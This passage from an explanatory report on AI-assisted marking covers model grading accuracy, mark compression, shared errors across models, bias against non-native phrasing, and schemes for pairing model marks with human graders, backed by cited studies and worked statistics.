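If both claims are right, a grader needs both the course context, to protect students who followed the lectures, and outside knowledge, to protect those who didn't. Jonas, who wrote "1" for the height of the tree, is one of those who didn't. His answer is correct under a standard definition, and the question didn't exclude it. The instructor's zero should change, but the model with the lecture extract gave the same mark. That model was perfect by the usual measures, which are based on agreement with the instructor. The students who wrote about media coverage have a much weaker case, because their question did state its limits.

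Schneider and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's opinion should only be used to raise a grade, since failing a student who deserved to pass is worse than passing one who didn't. This would protect students when a model is too strict about skipped steps. But it would also have let the answers about media coverage gain marks, which would have been unfair to students who kept to the question, so an instructor would still have to judge each increase.

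Many of these disputes would disappear if instructors wrote their conventions down. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend this for grading systems, with settings that instructors can edit for skipped steps, alternative methods and the seriousness of errors. The chemistry study argues that no rubric can cover every contingency in an exam taken by several hundred students. That is true of unusual answers, but a few lines could cover the definitions in use, the steps students may omit and the treatment of errors that carry forward. Some of these belong on the exam paper, where students can read them too. If the question had asked for the height of the tree "counting items", Jonas would have known what to write, and neither the model nor a human marker from another department would have needed to know what the lecture said.

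## Errors that different models share

Two human markers make partly different mistakes, so a second marking can cancel some of the errors in the first. A university might get the same benefit cheaply by having two or three language models from different companies mark each essay, but only if the models make different mistakes. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Corsi and colleagues' study of psychology assignments at three British universities.

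### Three universities and 27 prompts

The 761 assignments came from 125 students who volunteered work they had submitted between 2022 and 2025, according to OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report from the same project. These students may differ from their classmates who did not volunteer. The Cambridge essays came from exams, the Manchester Metropolitan work was coursework and Nottingham supplied both. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each assignment in a separate request. The prompts included no marked examples, because Corsi and colleagues wanted to test what a lecturer would get from an ordinary prompt.

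The researchers set aside 153 assignments as a calibration set, which they used to choose prompts and fit corrections, and kept the other 608 as a test set. They built 27 prompts from three choices with three options each:

- The prompt included no rubric, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric.
- It gave no information about the usual marks, or the share of calibration essays in each degree class, or that share plus a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle.
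- It asked for a mark straight away, for a judgement on each criterion first, or for a degree class first and then a mark within it.

Each of the three models did best with a different prompt, and none of those prompts included the full rubric. The full rubric added 1.26 marks to Gemini's average error and made no clear difference to the other two models. Telling the models how many essays fell in each class reduced Claude's and Gemini's average error by about half a mark. The warning about bunching did not help any of the models. Gemini's best prompt overall ranked 18th of the 27 prompts on Cambridge essays, but the calibration set had 27 Cambridge essays, so some of that is surely noise.

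The table shows the results on the test set. The degree classes and errors are for a weighted average of the three models' marks. Root-mean-square error is like the MAE but counts large errors more heavily.

| University | Essays | Best QWK | Same degree class as human | Root-mean-square error | Standard deviation of human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 63% | 7.3 | 9.0 |
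| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 35% | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 53% | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The last two columns show how the models compare with someone who gives every essay the average human mark without reading it. That person's root-mean-square error would equal the standard deviation of the human marks. The models did much better than that at Cambridge, but only slightly better at the other two universities.

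The MAE was 3.1 marks higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, but in the later analysis the mix of grades explains only 0.4 marks of that difference. Among essays that people had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the first results in May, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, had suggested that accuracy differed because some universities had a wider range of grades. The assignments also differed, and perhaps the consistency of the human marking did too, but the study can't separate these causes because each essay had only one moderated mark.

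### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models compressed their marks at all three universities. Where two essays differed by 10 marks according to the human markers, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The size and direction of the error depended heavily on the human mark:

| Human mark | Average error of the models' combined mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
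| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First) | −11.9 |

In the study's trend, an essay that human markers gave 75, a First, gets an average of about 64 from the models, while one they gave 45, a Third, gets about 56. The first essay drops to an upper second and the other rises to a lower second, shrinking the gap from 30 marks to 8. If the trend is extended, an essay would need a human mark of about 97 for the models to give it an average of 70, the minimum for a First. The highest human mark in the collection was 95. Individual marks scatter around the trend, so the models can still give some Firsts.

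Part of this pattern would appear with any second grader. Human marks contain random error, so some of the essays with the highest marks were lucky, and another marker will tend to mark those lower. Suppose a second person's marks had the same average and spread as the first's and correlated with them at 0.6, in the middle of the range Laming reported for university exams. On average, that person would give about 70 to an essay the first had marked 75, and about 52 to one marked 45. So chance could account for about 5 of the 11 marks that the higher-scoring student lost and 7 of the 11 that the lower-scoring student gained.

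The models used a narrower range of marks than a second human marker would. On the calibration set, the spread of their combined marks was about half that of the human marks at Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, and 70% at Nottingham. If two human markers correlated at 0.6, even a grader with no random error would show about 77% of the human spread. The compression therefore seems real, though its exact size depends on how reliable the human marks were.

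*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger compression in biology. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The study's statistical model predicts that the language models would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. On individual essays, the language models' overall mark ranged from 24 marks below the human mark to 21 above it. The researchers chose essays with a wide range of marks, and only one person had marked each, so chance errors in the human marks probably exaggerate the compression here too.

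Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric causes the compression, because adjacent levels often differ only by words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". It may contribute, but Claude and Gemini compressed the psychology marks with no rubric in the prompt. The Cardiff team also tried giving the models human marks, with and without the written feedback, but the improvements were modest and inconsistent. This makes it less likely that a few marked examples would have prevented the compression in the psychology study. However, examples helped a great deal with short answers in the data structures course, and fine-tuning on local marks helped at KAUST.

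### Correcting the average and restoring the spread

Claude marked too harshly on average, which was easy to correct. Adding 3.9, a figure taken from the calibration set, to each of its marks cut its MAE on the test set from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459.

Corsi and colleagues then stretched the marks away from the middle to match the spread of the human marks. Claude's QWK rose further, to 0.491, but its MAE rose to 7.58, which is worse than with no correction.

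To see why, let the human marks have standard deviation $s_h$ and the model's marks $s_m$, with correlation $r$ between them and no bias. Then

$$\text{RMSE}^2=s_h^2+s_m^2-2r\,s_h s_m$$

which is smallest when $s_m=r\,s_h$. The less a grader can tell good essays from bad ones, the closer to the middle its marks have to stay to keep this error small. Take $s_h=10$ and $r=0.5$, slightly above the rank correlation of 0.47 that the combined marks reached across the three universities.

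| Marks given | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average mark for every essay | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Compressed marks | 5 | 8.7 | 0.40 |
| The same marks stretched to the human spread | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

Stretching the marks doubles both the useful information about the essays and the noise. The stretched marks include about the right number of Firsts, but many go to the wrong students, and the root-mean-square error is no lower than if every essay had received the average mark. QWK still rises because using more of the scale raises the score. A linear correction can't improve the model's ranking of the essays, so a department has to choose between smaller errors and a more realistic spread of marks.

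This also suggests a weakness in the study's design. The researchers chose each model's prompt by its root-mean-square error, which favours marks bunched in a narrow range when correlation is low. Another prompt might have produced a wider spread of marks, but with larger errors on average.

### Why adding more models does not help much

All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Combining the models therefore helped very little. Quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.609 for the best single model to 0.616 for the best combination at Cambridge, from 0.334 to 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and from 0.409 to 0.420 at Nottingham. Averaging still has some use because it reduces the risk of relying on a weaker model. No single model was best at all three universities, and nobody could have known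 in advance which to choose.

Running the same model again doesn't help either. When each model marked 165 assignments five times, Gemini gave 99% of them the same degree class every time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 87%. These models were more stable than some of the graders described earlier, but their stability meant that they repeated their errors.

There is a simple formula for how much a panel is worth. If $n$ graders make errors of the same size, and any two graders' errors correlate at $r$, then their average is as accurate as the average of

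$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent graders. In the psychology study, the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 after allowing for the human mark. With $r=0.76$, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A hundred models with errors as closely related would be worth only 1.3.

However, these "errors" are differences from one human mark, which may be wrong. If it is, two perfect graders would both differ from it in the same direction. The psychology study alone therefore can't show how often the shared differences were the models' mistakes rather than the marker's.

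A task with many human judgements per item gives a better test. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The formula gives the panel 2.2 independent votes on the main set of 1,000 items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets, the best model clearly beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and judging sentences is a much narrower task than marking essays.

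*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On a set of essays by learners of English, the four models' agreement with one another, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.38, but their agreement with the human ratings was only 0.18. Human raters agreed with one another at 0.50, so noisy ratings can't explain the whole shortfall. The models also agreed more with one another than with people on six other sets of ratings, mostly of chatbot replies and conversations. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors.

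Missing context may partly explain these shared errors. The human raters had the original instructions, while the models had rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote from those instructions. On six of the seven sets, all the language models rated the work lower than people did, which could happen if the human raters followed an unwritten convention. If so, telling the models about the convention might reduce the error in all of them.

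Agreement between two models is weak evidence that a mark is right. The three models in the psychology study agreed most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Claude's confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors, and GPT-5.4 was slightly more confident when its errors were larger. The choice of model still matters to students despite the shared errors, because all three models gave the same degree class to only 56% of the assignments, according to OpRaise.

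### What the models reward

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling errors. Five of these features correlated reliably with human marks, and 20 with the models' combined marks. Together with the university, the features explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks and 38.5% of the variation in the combined marks. Averaging strengthens such correlations by removing noise, but the features and the university still explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's separate marks. Random error in the human marks doesn't fully explain the difference either. If it made up 40% of their variation, the features and the university would still explain less than a fifth of the rest.

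People and models both gave higher marks to longer, more information-dense assignments and to those with a richer vocabulary, so the difference between them is not simply that models reward style and people reward substance. The clear exception was sentence complexity, which raised the models' marks but had no detectable effect on the human ones. The three universities' criteria include style, so some reward for good writing is legitimate.

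The models also seem to have undervalued research and laboratory reports. At Manchester Metropolitan, they marked these 6.0 marks too low on average, compared with 1.4 for coursework essays. All three models did this, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so the result needs testing elsewhere.

An experiment that changes an answer's style but keeps its content can show, as correlations can't, whether the models respond to the style itself or to something that tends to come with it, such as a better argument. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every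 version out of 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, spelling and style.

The table shows how many marks the rewritten essays lost.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made almost no difference in mathematics and programming, where the models could check for a definite right answer. An essay's argument may lose some precision when rewritten in slang, which could explain part of the deduction. The study also had only one human score per question, so it doesn't show how much people would have taken off for the same changes. Newer models may be better at following the instruction to ignore style, and a department could easily repeat the test with a few of its own essays.

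### Second-language writers

If a model deducts marks for non-native phrasing, its errors will hurt some students more than others. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, looked for this in 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test used in university admissions. The set had 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human scores, then used it to score the set.

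Compression remained even after this training. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model moved 42% of the low essays and 27% of the high ones into the middle. It also treated language groups differently, keeping 86% of the high-band essays by German speakers in the high band but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. It moved just over half of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages to a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Within each band, it scored the European group 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a scale that runs to 5.

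Gayed rules out an uneven mix of languages in the training essays as the explanation. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers lower than average within each band and Spanish speakers higher. The remaining explanations are that the model penalises features of the writing outside the rubric, or that the essays within a band really differ in quality.

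Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in essay quality. The human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays are probably also stronger within each band. An unbiased scorer would then rate them higher too. The public data contain only the bands, so nobody can tell from them how much of the gap is bias. Some bias is plausible, because models in the rewriting experiment took marks off for non-native phrasing, although those were different models and the researchers had imitated the phrasing themselves.

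Whether it is unfair to deduct marks for unidiomatic English depends partly on the exam. TOEFL measures English, so graders can reasonably deduct marks for it there. In a biology or psychology essay, a student who explains the material correctly in awkward English should lose only the marks the rubric assigns to expression.

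## The model as a second grader beside the instructor

A model that undermarks some students would be unsafe as the only grader, but its marks could still draw attention to a page that the instructor skipped. In the second-grader arrangement, the instructor marks every answer, and the model's marks only help to decide which answers the instructor rereads. This adds work, but students get something close to double marking at low cost, and a person has still read everything they wrote. That matters to students, many of whom said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, according to ai@cam, an AI programme at the University of Cambridge.

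### From two marks to a re-reading list

The instructor marks first, without seeing the model's marks, because people tend to drift towards a mark they have already seen. The model then marks the same answers separately. Schneider and colleagues, who tried this with GPT-3.5 in 2023, divided both marks by the marks available, so that each ran from 0 to 1, and sorted the answers by the gap

$$|p_h-p_m|$$

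where $p_h$ is the instructor's scaled mark and $p_m$ the model's. The instructor starts with the largest gap, rereads the answer alongside the model's reasons, and changes the mark only if the answer itself justifies it.

When marks are scaled, any disagreement on a one-mark question produces a gap of 1, so it comes ahead of a 10-mark disagreement on a 20-mark question. If the exam total is what counts, it makes more sense to sort by unscaled marks, or to start with the answers that could move a student across a grade boundary. The conversion of ratings to scores also needs checking. In a sample that Schneider and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 rated an answer "somewhat close" to the instructor's, and the listing gives the model's score as 0.1. Under their conversion rule, that rating is worth 0.6, which would make the gap 0.4 instead of 0.9.

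Sorting by the raw gap works badly when the model is much harsher than the instructor. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, using rubric items worth 100 marks in total. GPT-6 Sol's totals averaged 48.1 marks below the assistants'. Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 41.2 below, but they correlated with the assistants' totals more strongly than any other model's, at 0.74. The models graded with a slightly different rubric and without a report from running the code, which may explain some of the harshness.

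If an assistant gave one project 20 marks too few, Opus 5.5 would typically be about 21 marks below the assistant on that project, compared with 41 on the others, so the project would land near the bottom of the list. Adding the average gap of 41 to all the model's marks would move the project towards the top.

A constant correction isn't enough when the model compresses its marks into a narrow range, as all the models tested by Corsi and colleagues did. Suppose a model typically gives 65 to an essay with a human mark of 77, and 61 to an essay with a human mark of 62. A gap of 12 is ordinary for the strong essay but would be a warning sign for the average one. A department that flagged every gap above 10 would mostly reread its best and worst essays. It could instead compare each gap with the usual gap at that human mark. However, some of the highest human marks are too high by chance, and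 this comparison would hide part of that error.

The two graders also need to be doing the same task. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Claude Fable 5 re-graded 40 chat-based exams and matched the original grade on only 35% of them, although 80% were within one grade level. The paper found that the disagreement came from the grading procedure, not the choice of model, because GPT-5.2 had graded turn by turn and Claude read finished transcripts. Recalculating the grades in a consistent way halved the disagreement.

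### How much a second mark adds

Let the instructor's random error have standard deviation $s_1$ and the model's $s_2$, and let the two errors correlate at $r$. The average of the two marks then has error variance

$$\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2+2r\,s_1s_2}{4}$$

If the instructor's and the model's errors each have a standard deviation of 4 marks and are independent, the error in the average of their two marks has a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.8. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 3.5.

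Adding a less accurate second grader can make the average mark less accurate than the first grader's mark alone. If the instructor's typical error is $s_1=4$ marks, the model's is $s_2=6$, and their errors have a correlation of $r=0.5$, the average has a typical error of 4.4 marks. The best weighting gives the model one seventh of the weight and lowers the error to 3.9 marks, too small an improvement on the instructor's 4 to justify much effort.

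The formula covers only random error. If both graders give fluent essays 3 marks too many, their average is also 3 marks too high. If only the model is biased, the average has half its bias, so averaging the assistants' totals with GPT-6 Sol's would have lowered the project marks by 24 on average.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) shows how the weighting of human and AI raters affects reliability. Two human and seven AI raters scored 30 students' written Chinese on two kinds of task from an American school exam, picture stories and email replies. With two tasks of each kind, the reliability of the average mark was 0.81 for two human raters and 0.71 for two AI raters. One human and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters. On the email task, however, one human and two AI raters were less reliable than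 one human and one AI rater, because all raters had equal weight and the second AI rater raised the AI share of the mark from a half to two thirds. The sample was small, and the AI raters date from 2025 or earlier.

A model might also notice different things than the instructor does. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) argues that human and machine scores together may cover more of what an exam is meant to measure and cancel some random error.

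When the model's mark only triggers a rereading, it matters through the gap, and the same quantities determine what the gap means. If both errors follow a bell curve around zero and the instructor's mark is $d$ above the model's, the expected error in the instructor's mark is

$$d\times\frac{s_1^2-r\,s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r\,s_1s_2}$$

If the instructor and the model are equally accurate, the instructor's expected error is half the gap between their marks, so an instructor who is 12 marks above the model is probably about 6 too high. If their errors are independent and the model's are typically twice as large, the instructor's expected error is only a fifth of the gap, or 2.4 marks. A noisy model therefore produces many large gaps that mostly reflect its own mistakes.

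Errors that the model and the instructor share make the gap between their marks smaller, because they cancel in the subtraction. If both overmark an essay by 8, for example, the gap is zero. If each grader's errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks, the standard deviation of the gap is 5.7 when the errors are independent and 4.0 when they correlate at 0.5.

### What flagging finds and misses

Suppose an instructor marks 1,000 scripts and makes a serious error on 50 of them. The model's marks flag 60% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950, so the instructor rereads 30 + 95 = 125 scripts. If the instructor recognises every error on a second reading, he or she finds 30 errors and misses 20. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the results under other assumptions.

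| Case | Scripts reread | Errors found | Errors missed | Rereadings that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags as above | 125 | 30 | 20 | 24% |
| 125 scripts chosen at random | 125 | 6 | 44 | 5% |
| Lower threshold: flags 80% of errors, 30% of the rest | 325 | 40 | 10 | 12% |
| Model shares more of the errors: flags 30%, 10% | 110 | 15 | 35 | 14% |
| Only 10 serious errors: flags 60%, 10% | 105 | 6 | 4 | 6% |

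In the main example, rereading flagged scripts finds almost five times as many errors as rereading the same number at random. Lowering the threshold means rereading another 200 scripts to find 10 more errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms the student, and a department might accept the extra work for a final exam but not for weekly homework.

The yield also depends heavily on how many errors there are, which departments seldom know. Sherwood (2026) points out in *How many exam grades include marking errors?* that even for England's national exams, the regulator's statistics don't show the share of grades with a marking error. If serious errors are rare, an instructor who finds nothing in sixteen flagged scripts may not read the seventeenth carefully.

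When several examiners share the marking, the gaps between their marks and the model's can also show that one of them is too harsh. If the examiner's and the model's errors are independent and both have a standard deviation of 4 marks, a single script can't show that an examiner is 2 marks too harsh. Over 100 scripts, the examiner's average gap has a standard error of only about 0.6 marks, so the harshness would be detectable, provided the scripts were allotted at random. Pinot de Moira (2010), in *Identifying Errant Markers*, concluded that checking a sample of scripts does little to improve the reliability of marks directly and mainly identifies markers for retraining. A model could check every script, so it might help with both.

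Tes (2024) reported that AQA, England's largest exam board, planned to test AI for this purpose on that summer's exams, without changing any marks. In AQA's earlier research, which predates current models, AI matched senior examiners' marks on 80% of shorter answers, including GCSE biology questions worth three and four marks, but on only 65% of six-mark answers. At that level of agreement, a single mismatch on a longer answer is weak evidence about the examiner's marking.

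### Errors that human graders missed

Flagging is useful only if models notice real errors that people miss. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (Ting and O'Briain, 2025), which describes using models alongside human graders in a final-year statistics course for astronomers at Ohio State University. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked four coding assignments by each of 10 students. The models had the lecturer's solution and the student's earlier answers, and were prompted to start from full marks, give generous partial credit and accept other valid methods. Humans gave all the official marks.

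Both models were still harsher than the human graders. Ting and O'Briain compared the recorded errors question by question and concluded that this was mostly because the human graders had missed real mistakes. For instance, Claude consistently caught incorrect matrix transposes in gradient calculations, which human graders often overlooked. The human graders had also deducted different amounts for similar omissions, such as a missing derivation.

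A printed example of the system's feedback shows how an instructor could use it. The student correctly calculated three moments of a distribution (the averages of $e$, $e^2$ and $e^3$) but did not derive the formula, and labelled the average of $e^2$ as the variance. The variance is that average minus the square of the mean. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the average of $e^2$ is 1/3. The model pointed out the confusion without deducting marks for it, and took off half a mark for the missing derivation. An instructor can check the point about the variance in seconds. Whether the half-mark deduction is fair depends on how much working the course expects, although the question had told students to show all their work.

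Gemini's comments were less useful. It sometimes penalised students heavily for acceptable choices in plot design, so a re-reading list based on its marks would have contained more false alarms.

Across the students' averages, the human marks accounted for 83% of the variation in Claude's marks and 63% of the variation in Gemini's. These figures are very uncertain because there were only ten students. Claude's corresponds to a correlation of 0.91, which could plausibly be from about 0.66 to 0.98, and Gemini's range overlaps most of that. The study doesn't count how many errors the human graders missed or how many of the models' objections were wrong, and it doesn't describe a blind check by anyone else. The human graders were senior undergraduates who had recently taken the course and usually wrote comments of two or three words. An experienced lecturer would probably have missed less. Still,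 the mistakes Claude found were the kind anyone can verify, and the model in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* also often identified mistakes correctly. For a busy course with student graders, the check looks worth having at about 10 cents per homework.

### AI judges beside teachers

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, has put AI judges beside teachers on a far larger scale. It uses comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns thousands of these choices into a score for each piece. In the usual form of the model, the probability that piece A beats piece B depends only on the difference between their scores $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

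$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

The company first asked language models for a mark on each piece, but some of the marks were baffling, so it switched to comparisons. Other researchers have found that comparing works better. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Shibata and Miyamura in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored essays by learners of English. The model's quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.021 with direct marking to 0.633 with comparisons. Since 0.021 is barely better than chance, a stronger model would probably gain less from comparisons.

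No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14 at 177 schools. Most schools left 90% of the judging to the AI, so it was more than a second grader, and its choices largely determined the scores. But the company handles disagreements much as it might with a second grader, by giving schools a list of them sorted by size. The teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI's scores agreed with 83% of them. Half of the disagreements involved pieces scored at most 15 points apart, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 40. Only 324 involved pieces more than 80 points apart.

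According to No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?*, the company reviewed all the big disagreements between the AI and teachers in four earlier assessments, asked schools to do the same, and found only human errors. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), the company's director of education and chief executive, attribute the errors mostly to wrong button presses and bad handwriting. Both explanations are plausible, and a teacher can easily confirm them by reading a typed copy. But the company sells the system, and its reviewers apparently knew which choice was the AI's. A fairer test would give typed copies of the disputed pairs to other teachers without telling them what the AI had chosen. Reviewing only disagreements also misses any pair that the AI and the teacher both got wrong.

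Christodoulou and Wheadon compare the 82–83% agreement between AI and teachers with the agreement of about 85% between two teachers. If the 85% refers to single choices, the comparison favours the AI because its scores pool many judgements. Averaging two graders' marks favoured the models at KAUST in a similar way.

*Comparative Judgement*, an explainer from the exam board AQA, says the method's biggest advantage is that many examiners judge each piece, so one rogue judgement can't decide the result. Some of that protection disappears when one model makes nine in ten of the judgements, because its mistakes tend to repeat. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that AI judges agree with one another more than people do, but acknowledge that a perfectly consistent system could be measuring something as trivial as length.

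Using AI judges may also narrow the spread of scores somewhat. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* describes an assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds in which schools with and without AI judges had the same average score, 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI and 46 without. The schools chose whether to use AI, so the two groups of pupils may have differed.

Independent evidence is scarce. Schools Week reported that a head of department at one school spent an hour and 12 minutes assessing 269 pupils, which shows how much time the method can save but not how accurate it is. The Research Schools Network described AI as more consistent than teachers in the English trials, but the agreement rates it gave were lower for AI (80–85%) than for teachers (85–90%).

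In the summer of 2026, the company piloted a version closer to ordinary double marking with 14 secondary schools. It used AI comparisons to mark every mock GCSE English script. Teachers marked a sample using the exam board's mark scheme, typically the equivalent of six or seven scripts each, without seeing the AI's marks. Software adjusted the AI's marks to fit the teachers' and flagged teachers' marks that were wildly different, and a senior marker made the final decision. The company was delighted with the pilot, but its account included no agreement figures. Most scripts had no teacher's mark to compare with the AI's, so this design could find far fewer disagreements than one in which the instructor marks everything.

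### Who gets a second look

Schneider and colleagues object to ranking answers by disagreement. Suppose the model marks like the instructor except that it rejects one valid argument. Students who use that argument will show large gaps between the two marks, so their answers will be reread more often even though the instructor was right the first time. Each rereading exposes them to a risk of losing marks that other students don't face. A model that undermarks unidiomatic English would single out second-language writers in the same way.

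The flags can also protect some students better than others. Say half of the 1,000 scripts come from second-language writers and each half contains 25 serious errors. If the flags catch 80% of the errors in one half and 40% in the other, they still catch 60% overall, but 5 errors remain in one half and 15 in the other.

This is a reason to check who gets flagged, but it doesn't seem a good reason to abandon flagging, because without it all 50 errors would remain. Williamson recommends monitoring the discrepancies to see whether they affect some groups more than others. A department can also mix randomly chosen scripts into the pile and hide which ones the model flagged. This makes the second reader less suspicious and gives a rough estimate of how many errors go unflagged. In the main example, 100 random scripts from the 875 unflagged ones would contain about two serious errors on average,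 with a 10% chance of containing none. Finding none would only rule out an error rate above about 3%.

Instructors may also put too much trust in the marks that nobody flagged. In the example, 2.3% of the unflagged scripts still contain a serious error, down from 5% before the check. If the model shares more of the instructor's errors, as in the fourth row of the table, 3.9% do. Agreement is least reassuring near a grade boundary. An essay that gets 69 from an instructor with a random error of 4 marks has about a 40% chance of deserving a First. If an equally accurate model with independent errors also gives it 69, the chance only falls to 36%.

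Instructors might also mark less carefully because they expect the model to catch their mistakes. At the same flagging rates, their serious errors would have to rise from 50 to 125 before marking with the check left as many errors as careful marking without it. A little carelessness therefore wouldn't cancel the benefit, as long as instructors still reread the flagged scripts properly.

### A rule that only raises marks

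The raise-only rule that Schneider and colleagues considered protects individual students, because no one can fail as a result of a flag from the model. It also deals with part of the selection problem, since a flag can no longer lower anyone's marks.

However, the rule leaves every overmarked script as it was, so results rise. How far they rise depends on how the department applies it. If the instructor rereads the flagged scripts and finds 15 that are 10 marks too low and 15 that are 10 marks too high, raising only the first group lifts the average of all 1,000 scripts by just 0.15 marks. Automatically giving each student the higher of the two marks has a much larger effect. For two unbiased graders with equal errors $s$ that correlate at $r$, it raises the average by

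$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}$$

which is 2.3 marks when $s$ is 4 and the errors are independent, and 1.6 when they correlate at 0.5.

When students compete for places, the rule can harm someone whose own mark was right. Suppose three students apply for two scholarships.

| Student | Deserved mark | First mark | After correction both ways | After raising only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 72 | 66 | 72 | 72 |
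| Ben | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Chloe | 68 | 74 | 68 | 74 |

Under the first marks, Chloe and Ben win the scholarships. If both errors are corrected, Amira and Ben win them, as they deserve to. If the instructor can only raise marks, Amira and Chloe win, and Ben loses his scholarship even though he was marked correctly.

A raise-only rule therefore makes some sense for a pass mark with no limit on how many can pass, but little for scholarships or ranked admissions. Its effect also depends on the model's bias. On the data science projects, GPT-6 Sol's marks differed from the assistant's by an average of 48.1, and its average shortfall was the same, so it almost never gave a project a higher mark than the assistant had. Without a correction for that harshness, its marks would have suggested almost no increases.

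If students haven't yet seen their marks, it is fairer to correct marks that are too high as well as those that are too low. A department that worries about lowering a mark because of a model's objection could require a second person to read the answer, without seeing either mark, before any reduction is made. In the example of 1,000 scripts, that would mean about 15 extra readings.

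## Letting the model mark first and sending some answers to a human

Using the model as a second marker adds to the instructor's work. It saves work only if it marks first and people mark only the answers that a rule refers to them. The model alone grades the rest, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well the rule selects the answers that people mark.

### Coverage and error

The usual rule relies on agreement between marks. Software has one model mark an answer several times, or has several models mark it, and takes the most frequent mark. If the share of runs that gave this mark reaches a threshold, the mark stands. Otherwise a person marks the answer. The two figures to know are coverage, which is the share of answers whose machine mark stands, and the error rate among those marks.

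Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers ten times each, and its most common mark is wrong for 120 of them. Suppose also that agreement among an answer's ten marks is a fairly good guide to whether the most common one is wrong.

| Runs that agree | Answers | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 600 | 18 |
| 8 or 9 | 200 | 24 |
| 6 or 7 | 120 | 36 |
| 5 or fewer | 80 | 42 |

The next table shows what happens at different thresholds. The last column assumes that people get 5% of the referred answers wrong.

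| Runs that must agree | Coverage | Error rate among accepted marks | Answers referred | Wrong marks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 12.0% | 0 | 120 |
| 6 | 92% | 8.5% | 80 | 82 |
| 8 | 80% | 5.3% | 200 | 52 |
| 10 | 60% | 3.0% | 400 | 38 |
| Refer everything | 0% | | 1,000 | 50 |

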